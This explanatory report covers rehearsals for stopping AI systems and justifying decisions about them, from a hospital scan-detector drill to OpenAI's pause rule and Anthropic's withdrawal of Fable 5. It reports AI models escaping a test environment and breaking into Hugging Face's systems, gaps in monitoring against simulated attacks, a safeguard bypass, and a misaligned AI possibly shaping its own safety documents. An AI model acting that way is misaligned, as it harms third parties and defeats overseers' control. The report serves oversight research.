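The following functional exercise uses invented figures. At night the hospital's detector processes 15 head scans an hour and normally flags 10% of them. A spare crew of two radiologists and a duty manager works in a training room, with a copy of the detector and a queue of old scans, while the usual shift looks after the real patients. The clinical lead, who normally decides whether to suspend the detector, has secretly agreed not to answer the phone. Under the written procedure, the duty manager can decide in the lead's absence.

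| Time | Event | What the controllers watch for |
|---|---|---|
| 00:20 | The tool silently stops flagging scans | Whether a radiologist notices without an alert |
| 02:00 | Monitoring software sends an alert that the tool has flagged none of the last 25 scans | Whether anyone reads it |
| 02:10 | The vendor's night desk, played by a controller, knows of no fault and needs an hour to check | Whether the crew waits for certainty |
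| 02:15 | A radiologist reads a scan with a small bleed that the tool has not flagged, though it sometimes misses small bleeds anyway | Whether the radiologist tells the manager |
| 02:20 | A senior emergency doctor phones to say that crash victims are on their way and asks the crew to leave the tool on | Whether the manager defers |
| 02:45 | A simulated patient with a large bleed, low in the queue, can no longer be saved | The end of the time budget |

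The alert is ambiguous because a working tool sometimes has a quiet spell. If it flags 10% of scans on average, the chance that it flags none of 25 is 0.9<sup>25</sup>, or about 7%. Suppose the vendor updated the software that evening, and that one update in 50 breaks the tool in this way. The chance of a fault, given the alert alone, is then:

0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.072) ≈ 22%

The tool is therefore probably working. But suppose that leaving a broken tool on until morning would do ten times as much harm as switching off a working one. Stopping is then the better choice whenever the chance of a fault is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Here the chance is 22%, so the manager should stop the tool.

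Needless stops are hard to score because a manager who stops a tool that later turns out to be sound may have made the right decision on the evidence available. The hospital should count every needless stop, because each one causes some disruption, but it should criticise the crew only for those that a reasonable check would have prevented.

To measure needless stops, the hospital has to repeat the exercise on nights when the tool is working. The same alert arrives, but none of the 25 scans contains a bleed. A manager who asks the radiologists learns that neither has seen one. The lack of flags is then no longer surprising, and the chance of a fault falls most of the way back to 2%, so the manager can leave the tool on. Without these nights, a crew could pass every exercise by switching the tool off at every alert.

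Suppose that on the night of the fault, the manager reads the alert at 02:08 and at 02:31 decides to stop the tool. A radiologist presses the button at 02:33. By 02:47, the emergency department knows the tool is off, and somebody has put the waiting scans in order by hand, so the hospital has reached a safe state.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to notice, from the alert | 8 minutes |
| Time to decide | 23 minutes |
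| Time to reach a safe state, from the decision | 16 minutes |
| Total, against 45 minutes available | 47 minutes |

The crew is two minutes late. If the manager spent 12 of the 23 minutes trying to reach the clinical lead, the hospital could tell managers to decide for themselves after one unanswered call. It could also shorten the 14 minutes the crew took to inform the emergency department and sort the queue after the button was pressed.

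The longest delay came first, when the monitoring software took 100 minutes to raise an alert. An alert after 15 scans in a row without a flag would arrive 40 minutes sooner. But a working tool will leave 15 scans in a row unflagged about 21% of the time, so staff would receive many more false alarms and might start to ignore them.

The exercise should continue after the stop, because a crew that finds recovery slow and chaotic may hesitate to stop the tool next time. At 04:00 a controller, playing the vendor, announces a fix. The crew has to find out who may approve a restart and what proof that person needs. It also has to recheck the 33 or so scans that went through the faulty tool, because the missing flags may have reassured the radiologists who read those scans. The hospital records how long it takes to restore normal service and whether the crew forgets any of the scans.

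Even ten successes in ten independent exercises would show, with 95% confidence, only that the crew's true success rate is above about 74%. The breakdown of times is useful after far fewer exercises, since even one can show that nobody knows who is in charge.

### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

Frontier AI companies have to make similar decisions about their own models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during cybersecurity evaluations and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the procedures the company introduced afterwards. Monitoring software reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and pages researchers and security engineers if the model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, the staff paged are expected to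 pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false.

The page can take time to reach staff. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had designed its tools to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert and the response each take all the time allowed, an hour passes between detection and pause, which may be too long depending on what the model can do in that time.

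The best feature of OpenAI's rule is that responders who are still unsure after half an hour have to stop the system. In the hospital exercise, the tool keeps running until somebody is confident enough to stop it. OpenAI's default should help when the usual decision-maker is away, because nobody has to convince the others with ambiguous evidence first. But a person still has to carry out the pause, so the rule depends on somebody answering the page at night.

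Whether responders stop an AI system also depends on what they accept as proof of a false alarm. If they receive 50 alerts a week and 49 are false, they may get used to finding an innocent explanation for each. OpenAI could test this by mixing staged alerts, both dangerous and harmless, with the real ones.

A drill that begins with a clear alert would have missed one of the weaknesses behind the July incident. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw signs of unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those signs were. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. An exercise of those rules should start with a researcher who is puzzled by something odd, because starting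 with a severe alert would skip the decision to escalate.

OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, leaving plenty of time for a 30-minute check. However, OpenAI improved this monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the result is weaker evidence than catching a new kind of misbehaviour would be.

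### Oversight after automatic shutdown

OpenAI's end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would remove the delay while someone wakes up, reads the evidence and decides. For a model that can do serious damage in minutes, there may be no other way to stop it in time.

People would still be needed, but mostly before or after the emergency. They would decide which behaviour should trigger a shutdown and how many false alarms to tolerate, check that the trigger works, and investigate each stop before approving a restart. Human oversight would move from what Gaube and colleagues call the real-time layer to the systemic layer. A company claiming human oversight of such a system would therefore need different evidence. How quickly a responder presses a button would matter less than whether staff notice that a trigger has become too lax, or refuse to restart a model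 when their managers are in a hurry.

They would also need to act when the automatic system fails, and the monitoring may fail often. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test in which Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitoring ten times. The monitoring caught eight every time and never caught 20 of them. The result comes from a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. Still, a shutdown procedure linked to that monitoring would have reliably stopped only a fifth of the attacks, and half would have continued until a person found them another way.

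A useful exercise would therefore be to disable the automatic trigger and see whether anyone notices, as examiners do with simulated reactors. Staff may be out of practice at stopping the system by hand. The task may also be harder than pressing a button because, according to Axios, a powerful AI system runs across many computers and has no single plug to pull.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5

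On 12 June 2026, Anthropic faced an unplanned test of its ability to withdraw a model. Three days earlier, it had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable's protections against misuse in cyberattacks, and Amazon told the US government.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) together give this sequence:

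| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 pm | The government phones Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 2:30 pm | The 90 minutes run out with the models still online |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a written directive barring all foreign nationals from using the models |
| About 10 pm | Users lose access |

Anthropic therefore took about nine hours to stop the model after the phone call, or less than five after the written directive. The nine hours are a poor measure of how fast the company can stop a model, because much of that time was spent disputing whether it should. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes frantic calls in which Anthropic argued that other available models could do the same things, while officials maintained that the weakness was dangerous. Accounts of the morning also conflict. A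 source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the warning came without prior communication, but an administration official told Axios that officials had already spent hours trying to persuade the company to pull the model.

The second figure is better evidence because the company was by then under a legal order. It shows that Anthropic could withdraw two models from all users in under five hours, on a Friday evening, with senior staff already involved. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that time went to legal advice rather than technical work. The episode provides no evidence about detection, because outsiders raised the alarm. Cutting off customers is also different from stopping an agent that is actively evading its overseers.

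Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive applied to foreign nationals, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore could not suspend access only for foreign nationals and had to suspend both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available as a fallback for customers. A tabletop exercise might have revealed the problem beforehand if a facilitator had asked how the company would cut off one group of users, though few people would have thought to ask about nationality.

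Restoring Fable 5 took far longer than stopping it. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the model returned on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline. In the meantime, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with officials and trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so some disruption continued after the restart.

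It is still disputed whether the stop was necessary. Anthropic later tested several weaker models and found that all of them could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access itself. Anthropic and the government had no agreed standard for how serious a weakness must be before a model should be taken offline.

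Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a standard for scoring techniques that get round a model's safeguards. It would score each technique on four things: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. An exercise could test such a standard by giving company staff and officials the same invented report and comparing their scores. If they disagree widely in a calm rehearsal, they will probably disagree in a real emergency too.

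### Rehearsals for the day after

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are also privately working through how the public and politicians might react to a catastrophe caused by AI. The executives think the most likely trigger is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expect a major event within six to twelve months.

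The planning includes worst-case scenarios, but according to Curi it focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. They are rehearsing for the political fallout, which begins after stopping a system would have done the most good. Curi describes no exercise in which staff find a dangerous model, decide to stop it and carry out the decision.

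The companies may run such exercises in private. OpenAI told Curi that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", which sounds like a tabletop exercise and could include a shutdown. Anthropic declined to comment. Outsiders therefore can't conclude that the companies never practise stopping their models, but they also can't count the "day after" meetings as evidence that they do.

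The political planning is still worthwhile. If a company has to explain itself to Congress while its engineers are containing an attack, both jobs could easily become harder. Executives could practice both in one exercise by starting the scenario a few hours earlier, when the first alert arrives, and letting the political questions depend on how quickly participants stop the system.

They could base some scenarios on real events. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends regular tabletop exercises based on past incidents and near misses, so that staff remember both the procedures and the lessons. A company could replay the events of 12 June with different staff and a different missing option. Some scenarios would have no good ending. Curi notes that anyone can already download many open-weight models, whose developers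 have published the trained model, and a developer can't recall those copies however well it has rehearsed.

### Objections to stop exercises

Exercises take a lot of staff time. The hospital's simulated night might occupy three crew members and three controllers for six hours each, a total of 36 hours of work for one result. FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises* shows planning and training time rising steadily from seminars to full-scale exercises.

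An organisation can save time and money by using the simplest exercise that could reveal the weakness it is worried about. Drills are especially useful because they are easy to repeat. A surprise phone call each week takes a few minutes and gives 52 measurements a year of whether the decision-maker can be reached. If the person answers 48 of the calls in time, the true rate is probably between about 81% and 98%. The hospital could then save its simulated nights for testing what a phone call can't, such as whether the manager would resist a senior doctor.

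Companies may also want to keep their exercises secret, because a detailed account of how staff shut a model down could help an attacker, and a bad result could damage the company's reputation. The risk of helping an attacker is a good reason to withhold technical details, but not everything. OpenAI has published its 30-minute limit without explaining how its staff pause a run, and could likewise publish how often they meet it. Outsiders can also examine a system without exposing it to attackers. According to Axios, the research organisation METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which have since been patched. Protecting a company's reputation is a poor reason for secrecy, because regulators and customers most need to know about the bad results.

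If staff know the date of an exercise, the decision-maker will keep a phone nearby and the crew will reread the procedure beforehand. An announced exercise is still good for training, but to measure readiness the organisation should keep the date secret, as with planted errors. Because staff may then mistake a real alert for a test, they have to treat every alert as real. Controllers also need a way to call off the exercise at once if a real emergency begins.

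The most serious objection is that an exercise could halt a service people depend on. Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports widespread frustration in the cybersecurity and technology industries when the model became unavailable. In a hospital, an interruption could delay a diagnosis.

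Some organisations can take risks in their tests. Willison, who writes a blog about software, quotes a game developer whose team breaks things on purpose to test its recovery procedures and can undo a bad change in 30 seconds. Willison finds it hard to imagine working this way on software with higher stakes.

A hospital should start with a copy of the tool, as in the worked example, and move to the live one only when staff have shown they can manage without it. Even then, it can stop part of the service first. Zhang and colleagues recount that during a real incident in February 2024, Google paused only the Gemini model's ability to generate images of people. Software can make such partial stops easier. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or an entire company account in an emergency.

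Partial stops can't reveal every hidden dependency. The hospital's appointment system might rely on the detector's output without anyone in radiology knowing until the whole tool was switched off. Briefly switching off the whole tool, at a quiet time and with extra radiologists on duty, would expose this at much less risk than a real failure. If the hospital considers even ten minutes without the tool too dangerous, it has learned that its written stop procedure is unsafe on a busy night and that it needs a fallback before it can rely on switching the tool off.

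## Rehearsing the justification of decisions

After a hospital switches off an AI tool, or a patient is harmed because nobody switched it off, a regulator, a court, the patient's family or the hospital's board will ask for reasons. A *justification procedure* is a required process for giving checkable reasons for relying on, overriding, deploying or stopping an AI system. A *justification rehearsal* is an exercise in which people carry out this procedure before they need it in a real inquiry or emergency.

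### Three questions for an inquiry

Suppose the haemorrhage detector misses a small bleed in an 84-year-old patient, the radiologist accepts the result, and another doctor finds the bleed two days later. An inquiry could ask three questions:

1. *What happened in this case?* The hospital has to establish what the tool reported, which version was running, when the radiologist opened the scan and what the report said.
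2. *Why was it right to rely on the AI, or to override it?* The radiologist has to give reasons for accepting this result.
3. *Why may the hospital use the tool at all, and why is it still running?* The clinical lead who approved the tool has to defend that decision.

A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. The logs might show that the radiologist looked at the scan for four minutes without showing why it seemed normal. The hospital might have had excellent reasons to buy the tool even if the radiologist was careless that night.

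Two papers make similar distinctions. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) separates explaining how a decision came about from justifying it, which means giving the reasons that make it acceptable. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates justifying a system's deployment from a person's ability to contest a single decision. It adds that when a human has the final say, the person affected also needs to know how that human used the AI's recommendation.

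When people give their reasons also matters. According to Brandes, US courts judge a government agency on the grounds it gave when it acted. The agency may elaborate on those grounds later but may not add new ones, because courts suspect the agency made them up afterwards. A hospital inquiry need not follow that rule, but it has the same problem, because a radiologist who now knows about the bleed can't easily recall how the scan looked before they knew.

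### How a procedure can exist and still fail

Many organisations have a procedure for recording the reasons for decisions but collect few reasons through it. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million cases in which staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode a computer's drug warning. Staff could pick a reason from a menu or type their own. They gave no reason for 37.7% of the overrides, and for another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which records that a physician approved the override but not why. Of the 13,461 reasons they typed, 68% were nonsense, such as "CCCC". Staff may have been right to dismiss many of the warnings quickly, but nobody could tell which from these records.

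Some procedures also require a reason only when the reviewer rejects the AI's result. For a radiologist, this makes accepting the result less work, and the hospital will have no record of why the radiologist accepted the result that missed the bleed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a reason for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. At 20 seconds each, reasons for 60 scans would take 20 minutes of every shift, so a hospital might require them only for high-risk patients.

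Even a properly worded reason may fit any case. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, online platforms must give reasons when they restrict someone's content. Brandes examined 25 of these statements, each from a different platform, and found that in 18 of them, or 24 under a stricter reading, the free text never explained why the item broke the rule. A language model did the coding and Brandes checked it, so the exact count is uncertain, but few statements gave a usable reason under either reading.

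Software can't fix this by checking that every field is filled in. Brandes distinguishes four properties of a record. *Conformance* means that it has the right form, which software can check. *Adequacy* means that its answers are specific enough to use, which takes a human reader to judge. *Fidelity* means that it is true, which nobody can establish without looking outside the record. The *merits* concern whether the decision was right. Even when the decision was wrong, a good record can help a reviewer find the mistake.

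In practice, records may not accurately reflect what happened. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe et al., 2025) surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems. 87% said their organisation recorded information automatically, but 16% said it had found problems in its records, such as missing details, and 23 people said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed data in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit. An auditor who saw only the altered data would have had no reason to object, though an online survey can't establish how common this is.

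Organisations can also lose track of why they consider a whole system safe. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, recounts in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the aircraft's manufacturers wrote its safety case, that very few people at the Nimrod's home base knew the safety case existed, and that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. About 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, still lacked a proper remedy. Haddon-Cave concluded that people who operate and maintain equipment should have a major role in writing its safety case, and that the military should call it a "risk case" so that nobody starts by assuming the equipment is safe.

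Bloomfield (2026) argues in *Understanding* that AI makes this kind of failure more likely because software can now produce coherent safety documents faster than anyone can understand them. People also tend to overestimate their own understanding, which psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They feel sure they know how something works until someone asks them to explain it step by step. A rehearsal lets someone ask for that explanation when a bad answer harms nobody.

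### The proof drill

The simplest rehearsal is the *proof drill*, which Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology manager, proposes in *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Staff from several departments take one recent case in which an AI influenced the outcome and reconstruct it from records within a set time. They put the evidence into a small file that an independent reviewer can follow from beginning to end.

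The file has four required contents:

| Content | What it includes | For the missed bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Audit trail | The input, the AI's output, any human edits and the action taken, all with times | The scan, the tool's result and the signed report |
| System in force | The version, instructions and key settings at the time, with approval for important changes | The software version running that night and its threshold for flagging a scan |
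| Chain of reliance | The inputs that shaped the outcome, and where they came from | The images and the patient's notes, with their sources |
| Accountability and learning | The person responsible, the checks made, monitoring data from the period, and reasons for later changes | The radiologist's name, the month's error figures and any new instruction to staff |

Bouzoukas illustrates the need with an invented firm that uses AI to sort customer complaints, some of them about safety. A reviewer asks why one complaint received low priority. The firm can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart, but no dated record connecting the complaint to the AI's output, any human review and the final decision, so the reviewer has to rely on what staff say must have happened.

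Bouzoukas suggests starting with a 72-hour limit for some kinds of work and adjusting it to the risk. The drill applies only where a consequential step, such as a case's priority, would have been different without the AI's output. Staff may redact sensitive data as long as a reviewer can still trace and verify the evidence. If the file has gaps, the organisation makes someone responsible for closing them and repeats the drill. Bouzoukas treats a failed drill as a sign of weak controls, not as proof of wrongdoing.

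In a drill at the hospital, someone from outside radiology might draw a case at random from the previous month at 9 am on Monday. By Tuesday evening the team has the scan, the tool's result and the signed report. On Wednesday it discovers that the vendor updated the software on the day of the scan and that nobody recorded the time. The team delivers the file after 55 hours, well within the limit, but cannot tell which version analyzed the scan. The hospital therefore fails the drill and learns that it has to log the time of every update. It should repeat the drill with a case from another update day, since a case from an ordinary day would not test the new logging.

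Random selection matters because a team that picks its own case will probably pick a tidy one. A single drill is also weak evidence. If the hospital could rebuild only 80% of its cases, it would still pass any one drill 80% of the time. It would have only about a 7% chance of passing twelve monthly drills in a row:

0.8<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.07

A complete file can also be false. A log entry that the radiologist reviewed the scan is more convincing if the image viewer, which the radiologist doesn't control, recorded someone scrolling through the images at that time. The reviewer should therefore check at least one important entry against a separate source.

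The four contents don't require the team to find out why the radiologist accepted the tool's result. The hospital could add this step by showing the radiologist the scan and the tool's output again, without the eventual diagnosis, and asking for the reasons. The reviewer would then compare the answer with the radiologist's note from that night. The radiologist can expand on a note such as "no bleed seen; old scarring on the left", but if the note is blank, the hospital has no evidence of the original reasons, however sensible the new ones are.

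Bouzoukas's article argues for the drill but reports no trials of it. The argument is that the drill directly imitates the task, since an inspector who asks for the file of a single case is asking for exactly what the team has practised.

### Testing whether a decision-maker understands

A hospital that can reconstruct every individual case may still be unable to explain why it uses the tool. Organizations usually justify such a decision with a safety case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, because nobody could write one otherwise. Haste and AI-written documents have made it weaker evidence, so Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose testing the person who makes the decision.

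They developed the tests around an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent to write some of the robots' software. The person deciding has to understand four things, which Barrett and colleagues call *objects of understanding*:

- the *safety justification*, meaning the claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe enough;
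- the *system in context*, which includes the coding agent, the checks on its code, the robots and the people near them;
- the *decision in its frame*, meaning what the decision is for and what follows if it is wrong;
- the *choice of frame*, meaning why the company is considering this decision instead of an alternative, such as training its engineers better.

A manager could understand the first three perfectly and still answer the wrong question, so Barrett and colleagues treat the choice of frame as a condition for the rest.

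For each object, the decision-maker has to demonstrate five capabilities. The tests below are for the system in context:

| Capability | Sample test | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Describe the system to a colleague without notes, then take 15 minutes of questions | The colleague can correctly restate the dangers and the controls |
| Reason | With the safety case closed, work out how the agent's actions could lead to harm | The account matches the safety case, or the decision-maker can defend the differences |
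| Predict | Say how the risks would change under six hidden scenarios, such as overseers having half the capacity | At least five predictions are correct or well reasoned |
| Challenge | Find two or three errors that an expert has planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are | The decision-maker finds and explains all of them |
| Revise | Suppose the measurements of how well the code checks work prove unreliable, and find the smallest repair to the argument | The repair follows the rules of the safety-case method |

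The tests take away the help that can hide a lack of understanding. Someone with the document open can read out its argument without understanding it, but to predict the effect of a change the document never mentions, they must understand how the parts fit together. In the planted-error test, Barrett and colleagues accept well-argued false alarms. This makes sense for a manager reading one safety case, but would not for a reviewer with hundreds of outputs to clear.

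Nobody running a company can understand every detail of a complex system, so Barrett and colleagues allow *warranted deference*. The decision-maker may rely on someone else's understanding of a part, but has to know what that part does in the argument and give good reasons for trusting the other person. Deference can form a long chain, for example from the chief executive to the chief technology officer, then to the head of research, and then to the safety engineers. One of the tests is to ask the decision-maker what they would do if they learned that the technical team had not understood a risk either.

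The decision-maker also keeps a register of what they do not understand. Each entry records how well they grasp the item and whether the decision depends on grasping it. These entries come from the RobotCorp exercise:

| Item | Grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal design of the AI model | Its role only | No | Record the gap and carry on |
| How well the oversight controls perform | Its role only | Yes | Close the gap, justify deferring to someone, or do not decide |
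| Where the safety case's 1-in-10,000 target comes from | Not at all | Yes | The same |

The register gives a manager a respectable way to say "I don't know". Without one, a manager who admits not knowing the model's internal design may look less competent than one who keeps quiet about the 1-in-10,000 target. Someone still has to check the third column, because a manager in a hurry could mark an awkward gap as irrelevant.

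Four people of varied backgrounds, supported by a research leader and Bloomfield, worked on RobotCorp for 12 weeks. They began with a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its own use of a Gemini model, and found that it did not apply to RobotCorp. It relied on oversight inside Google that a customer does not get with the model, and Barrett and colleagues took its threshold for severe harm to be above $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp's was $10 million. The team ended up changing the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep paying for better controls and more evidence. A hospital could easily find the same problem if its vendor's safety case assumes two radiologists on every shift and the hospital has one.

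As of the paper's publication in August 2026, the team had designed the tests but had not tried them on decision-makers, so there is no evidence yet that people who pass make better decisions, or even that the tests separate people who understand from those who don't. The evidence so far is that team members who wrote the statements had to admit gaps in their understanding of a safety case they had helped to build. That is encouraging, but they were volunteers in a role play whose careers were not at stake, so they had no reason to hide what they didn't know.

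The marking needs work too. In several tests, the project group would judge the answer by consensus or the decision-maker would judge it alone, and a company under pressure to deploy could turn this into a formality. The planted-error test has only three errors, so a manager who finds 70% of errors on average would still find all three about 34% of the time. An organisation would do better to have an outsider mark the tests and to treat any single result as a reason to ask further questions.

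Barrett and colleagues add an AI-specific argument for these tests. If a company lets an AI system help write its own safety documents, a misaligned system could shape the documents to win approval. A decision-maker who has to defend the argument without the documents or the AI is harder to mislead in this way.

### Moral exercises

Someone can know exactly what an AI system does and still judge badly whether it is acceptable. Crafa and Scantamburlo argue that most work on oversight concentrates on procedures and neglects the overseer's moral judgement. In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025), they propose group sessions in which people practise that judgement on a specific AI system. They took the idea from the way early monastic communities made decisions together.

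The approach has three pillars. First, participants draw on their own experience and conscience as well as their technical role. Second, they listen closely to one another, because no single person sees the whole problem. Third, the session has a clear structure that organisers can adapt to the setting. The session is meant to develop practical wisdom, the ability to apply moral principles well in a particular situation.

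A full session has three steps:

1. *Introduction.* The moderators describe the AI system and explain how the session works.
2. *Exploring the problem.* Each person writes down risks and recommendations by hand, in a small space, and chooses the most important of each. They sit in a circle and read their choices aloud without adding any comment, while the others take notes. Each then reads out one recommendation from somebody else that seemed especially relevant.
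3. *Working out the insights.* Small groups look for points that many people raised and for isolated ones worth keeping. They agree on a shortlist, and the moderators combine the lists into a ranking.

Crafa and Scantamburlo ran three pilot studies between June and December 2024:

| Participants | Length | AI system discussed | Steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 staff of a digital services company in Milan | Half a day | The company's own assistant for searching internal documents, then in testing | All three |
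| 20 researchers and professionals at a workshop in Germany | 90 minutes | An invented university's AI tutor | First two |
| 15 students at a German university | 90 minutes | An AI tutor offering study, career and emotional support | First two |

The Milan staff worried about outdated answers, privacy, and colleagues talking to each other less. They largely agreed that the company needed a multidisciplinary committee to monitor the assistant's quality. The company used a report of the session to develop the assistant further. On a five-point scale, the staff gave an average of 4.8 for how comfortable they felt and 4.2 for how much the session stimulated ethical reflection. They all gave the top score to the idea that practising their moral abilities was useful in their profession.

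The workshop participants were attentive, but they tended to rely on stock phrases from AI ethics, such as "human in the loop". Crafa and Scantamburlo suggest that the invented tutor mattered less to these participants than the assistant did to the people in Milan, who would have to work with it. This is a reason for a hospital to use its own haemorrhage detector in the session rather than a textbook case.

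In the student group, one participant would have put sustainability first, but the group settled on shared concerns such as data privacy. The student may have learned from the others, or the group may have passed over an unusual concern in favor of a popular one. Some workshop participants feared the second. Both groups had skipped the third step, in which isolated points are reconsidered.

The pilots are good evidence that people will take such a session seriously and that it can produce usable recommendations, but much weaker evidence about oversight. Crafa and Scantamburlo did not measure whether anyone's judgement improved, and acknowledge that they do not yet have a good way to measure it. They moderated the sessions themselves and had no comparison group that spent the same half day in an ordinary meeting. No participant had to decide whether to override or stop a running system.

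Rank is another difficulty. Some Milan participants felt that reading aloud in turn gave everyone an equal voice, while others were uneasy about speaking in front of their superiors. A nurse may not want to read out "we should switch this off" next to the manager who bought the tool. One participant suggested making the answers anonymous. That would help, but staff also need practice in raising such objections openly.

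The rule against comments protects quiet people, but it also means that nobody has to defend a view against a hard question, as they would at an inquiry. To make a moral exercise a full rehearsal for justifying decisions, a hospital would need to add a stage in which somebody asks hard questions, such as why faster treatment for most patients justifies a higher risk for a few.

### Passing one rehearsal and failing another

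Each form tests something different:

| Rehearsal | What it tests | A typical failure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof drill | Records | Nobody can establish which software version was running | A proposal, with no published trial |
| Understanding tests | The decision-maker's grasp of the system and the safety case | The manager cannot predict what a change would do | Tests designed but not yet taken |
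| Moral exercise | Ethical judgement, though without a pass mark | Nobody asks who bears the risk | Three small pilots, with no measure of improvement |

The case of the 84-year-old patient shows how the results can differ. Suppose the hospital draws her case for a proof drill. Within 40 hours the team produces the scan, the tool's result, the software version, the radiologist's report and the month's error figures. An outside reviewer follows the file easily, and the hospital passes.

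The clinical lead then takes an understanding test. The vendor's safety case promises that the tool finds at least 94% of bleeds. In this invented example it finds 96% of them in patients under 80 but only 85% in older patients, who had 10% of the bleeds in the vendor's data:

0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 85% = 94.9%

The examiner asks what would happen in a winter when older patients have 40% of the bleeds. The lead replies that nothing would change, because the tool is the same. In fact the rate would fall below the promised minimum:

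0.6 × 96% + 0.4 × 85% = 91.6%

The hospital has excellent records of its use of the tool, but the person responsible for the tool does not understand it. More proof drills would not reveal this, because each file concerns only one patient.

Suppose the lead studies the safety case and passes a second test. The lead can now explain that, of every 100 bleeds that winter, the tool would miss about 2.4 in younger patients and 6 in older ones, so older patients would suffer about 71% of the misses. The lead might still never have considered whether that is fair, or whether a radiologist should read every older patient's scan without seeing the tool's result first. In a moral exercise, a nurse from the geriatric ward might raise the issue immediately. Nobody could mark the lead's answer right or wrong, but without an answer, the lead would be unprepared for the family's questions.

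Another hospital could have the opposite problem. Its clinical lead might understand the tool thoroughly and have thought hard about older patients, while its software overwrites the tool's results every 30 days. The lead could defend the tool convincingly in general but could not tell the family the tool's result for their mother.

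## How to tell whether a justification rehearsal works

A hospital that has spent a year on proof drills, understanding tests or moral exercises will want to know whether they worked. That could mean four different things:

- *Timeliness*: people gave their reasons before the deadline.
- *Accuracy*: the reasons match the records.
- *Influence*: the reasons were what moved the decision.
- *Improvement*: rehearsing makes people's later decisions better.

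A rehearsal can meet each of these standards without meeting the next. Suppose the haemorrhage detector finds no bleed, and a radiologist has an hour to explain why they accepted that result. After ten minutes, the radiologist answers that the bright spot on the scan looked the same on the patient's earlier scan. The answer is timely, but the image viewer's log may show that nobody opened the earlier scan. If the log shows that the radiologist opened it, the answer is also accurate. But the radiologist might already have decided to accept the result because the tool had found nothing, and then glanced at the earlier scan out of habit. Even if the comparison was the real reason, explaining it to an examiner may not help the radiologist spot the next bleed.

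People who expect questions about their decisions may look harder at a scan, even if they are bad at reporting their reasons. A hospital therefore can't tell from the quality of people's explanations whether its rehearsals improve decisions.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

Psychologists have found that people can give convincing reasons that had no influence on their choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of the 15 rounds they used sleight of hand to swap in the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, an effect psychologists call *choice blindness*. After most of the other swaps, they explained a choice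 they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

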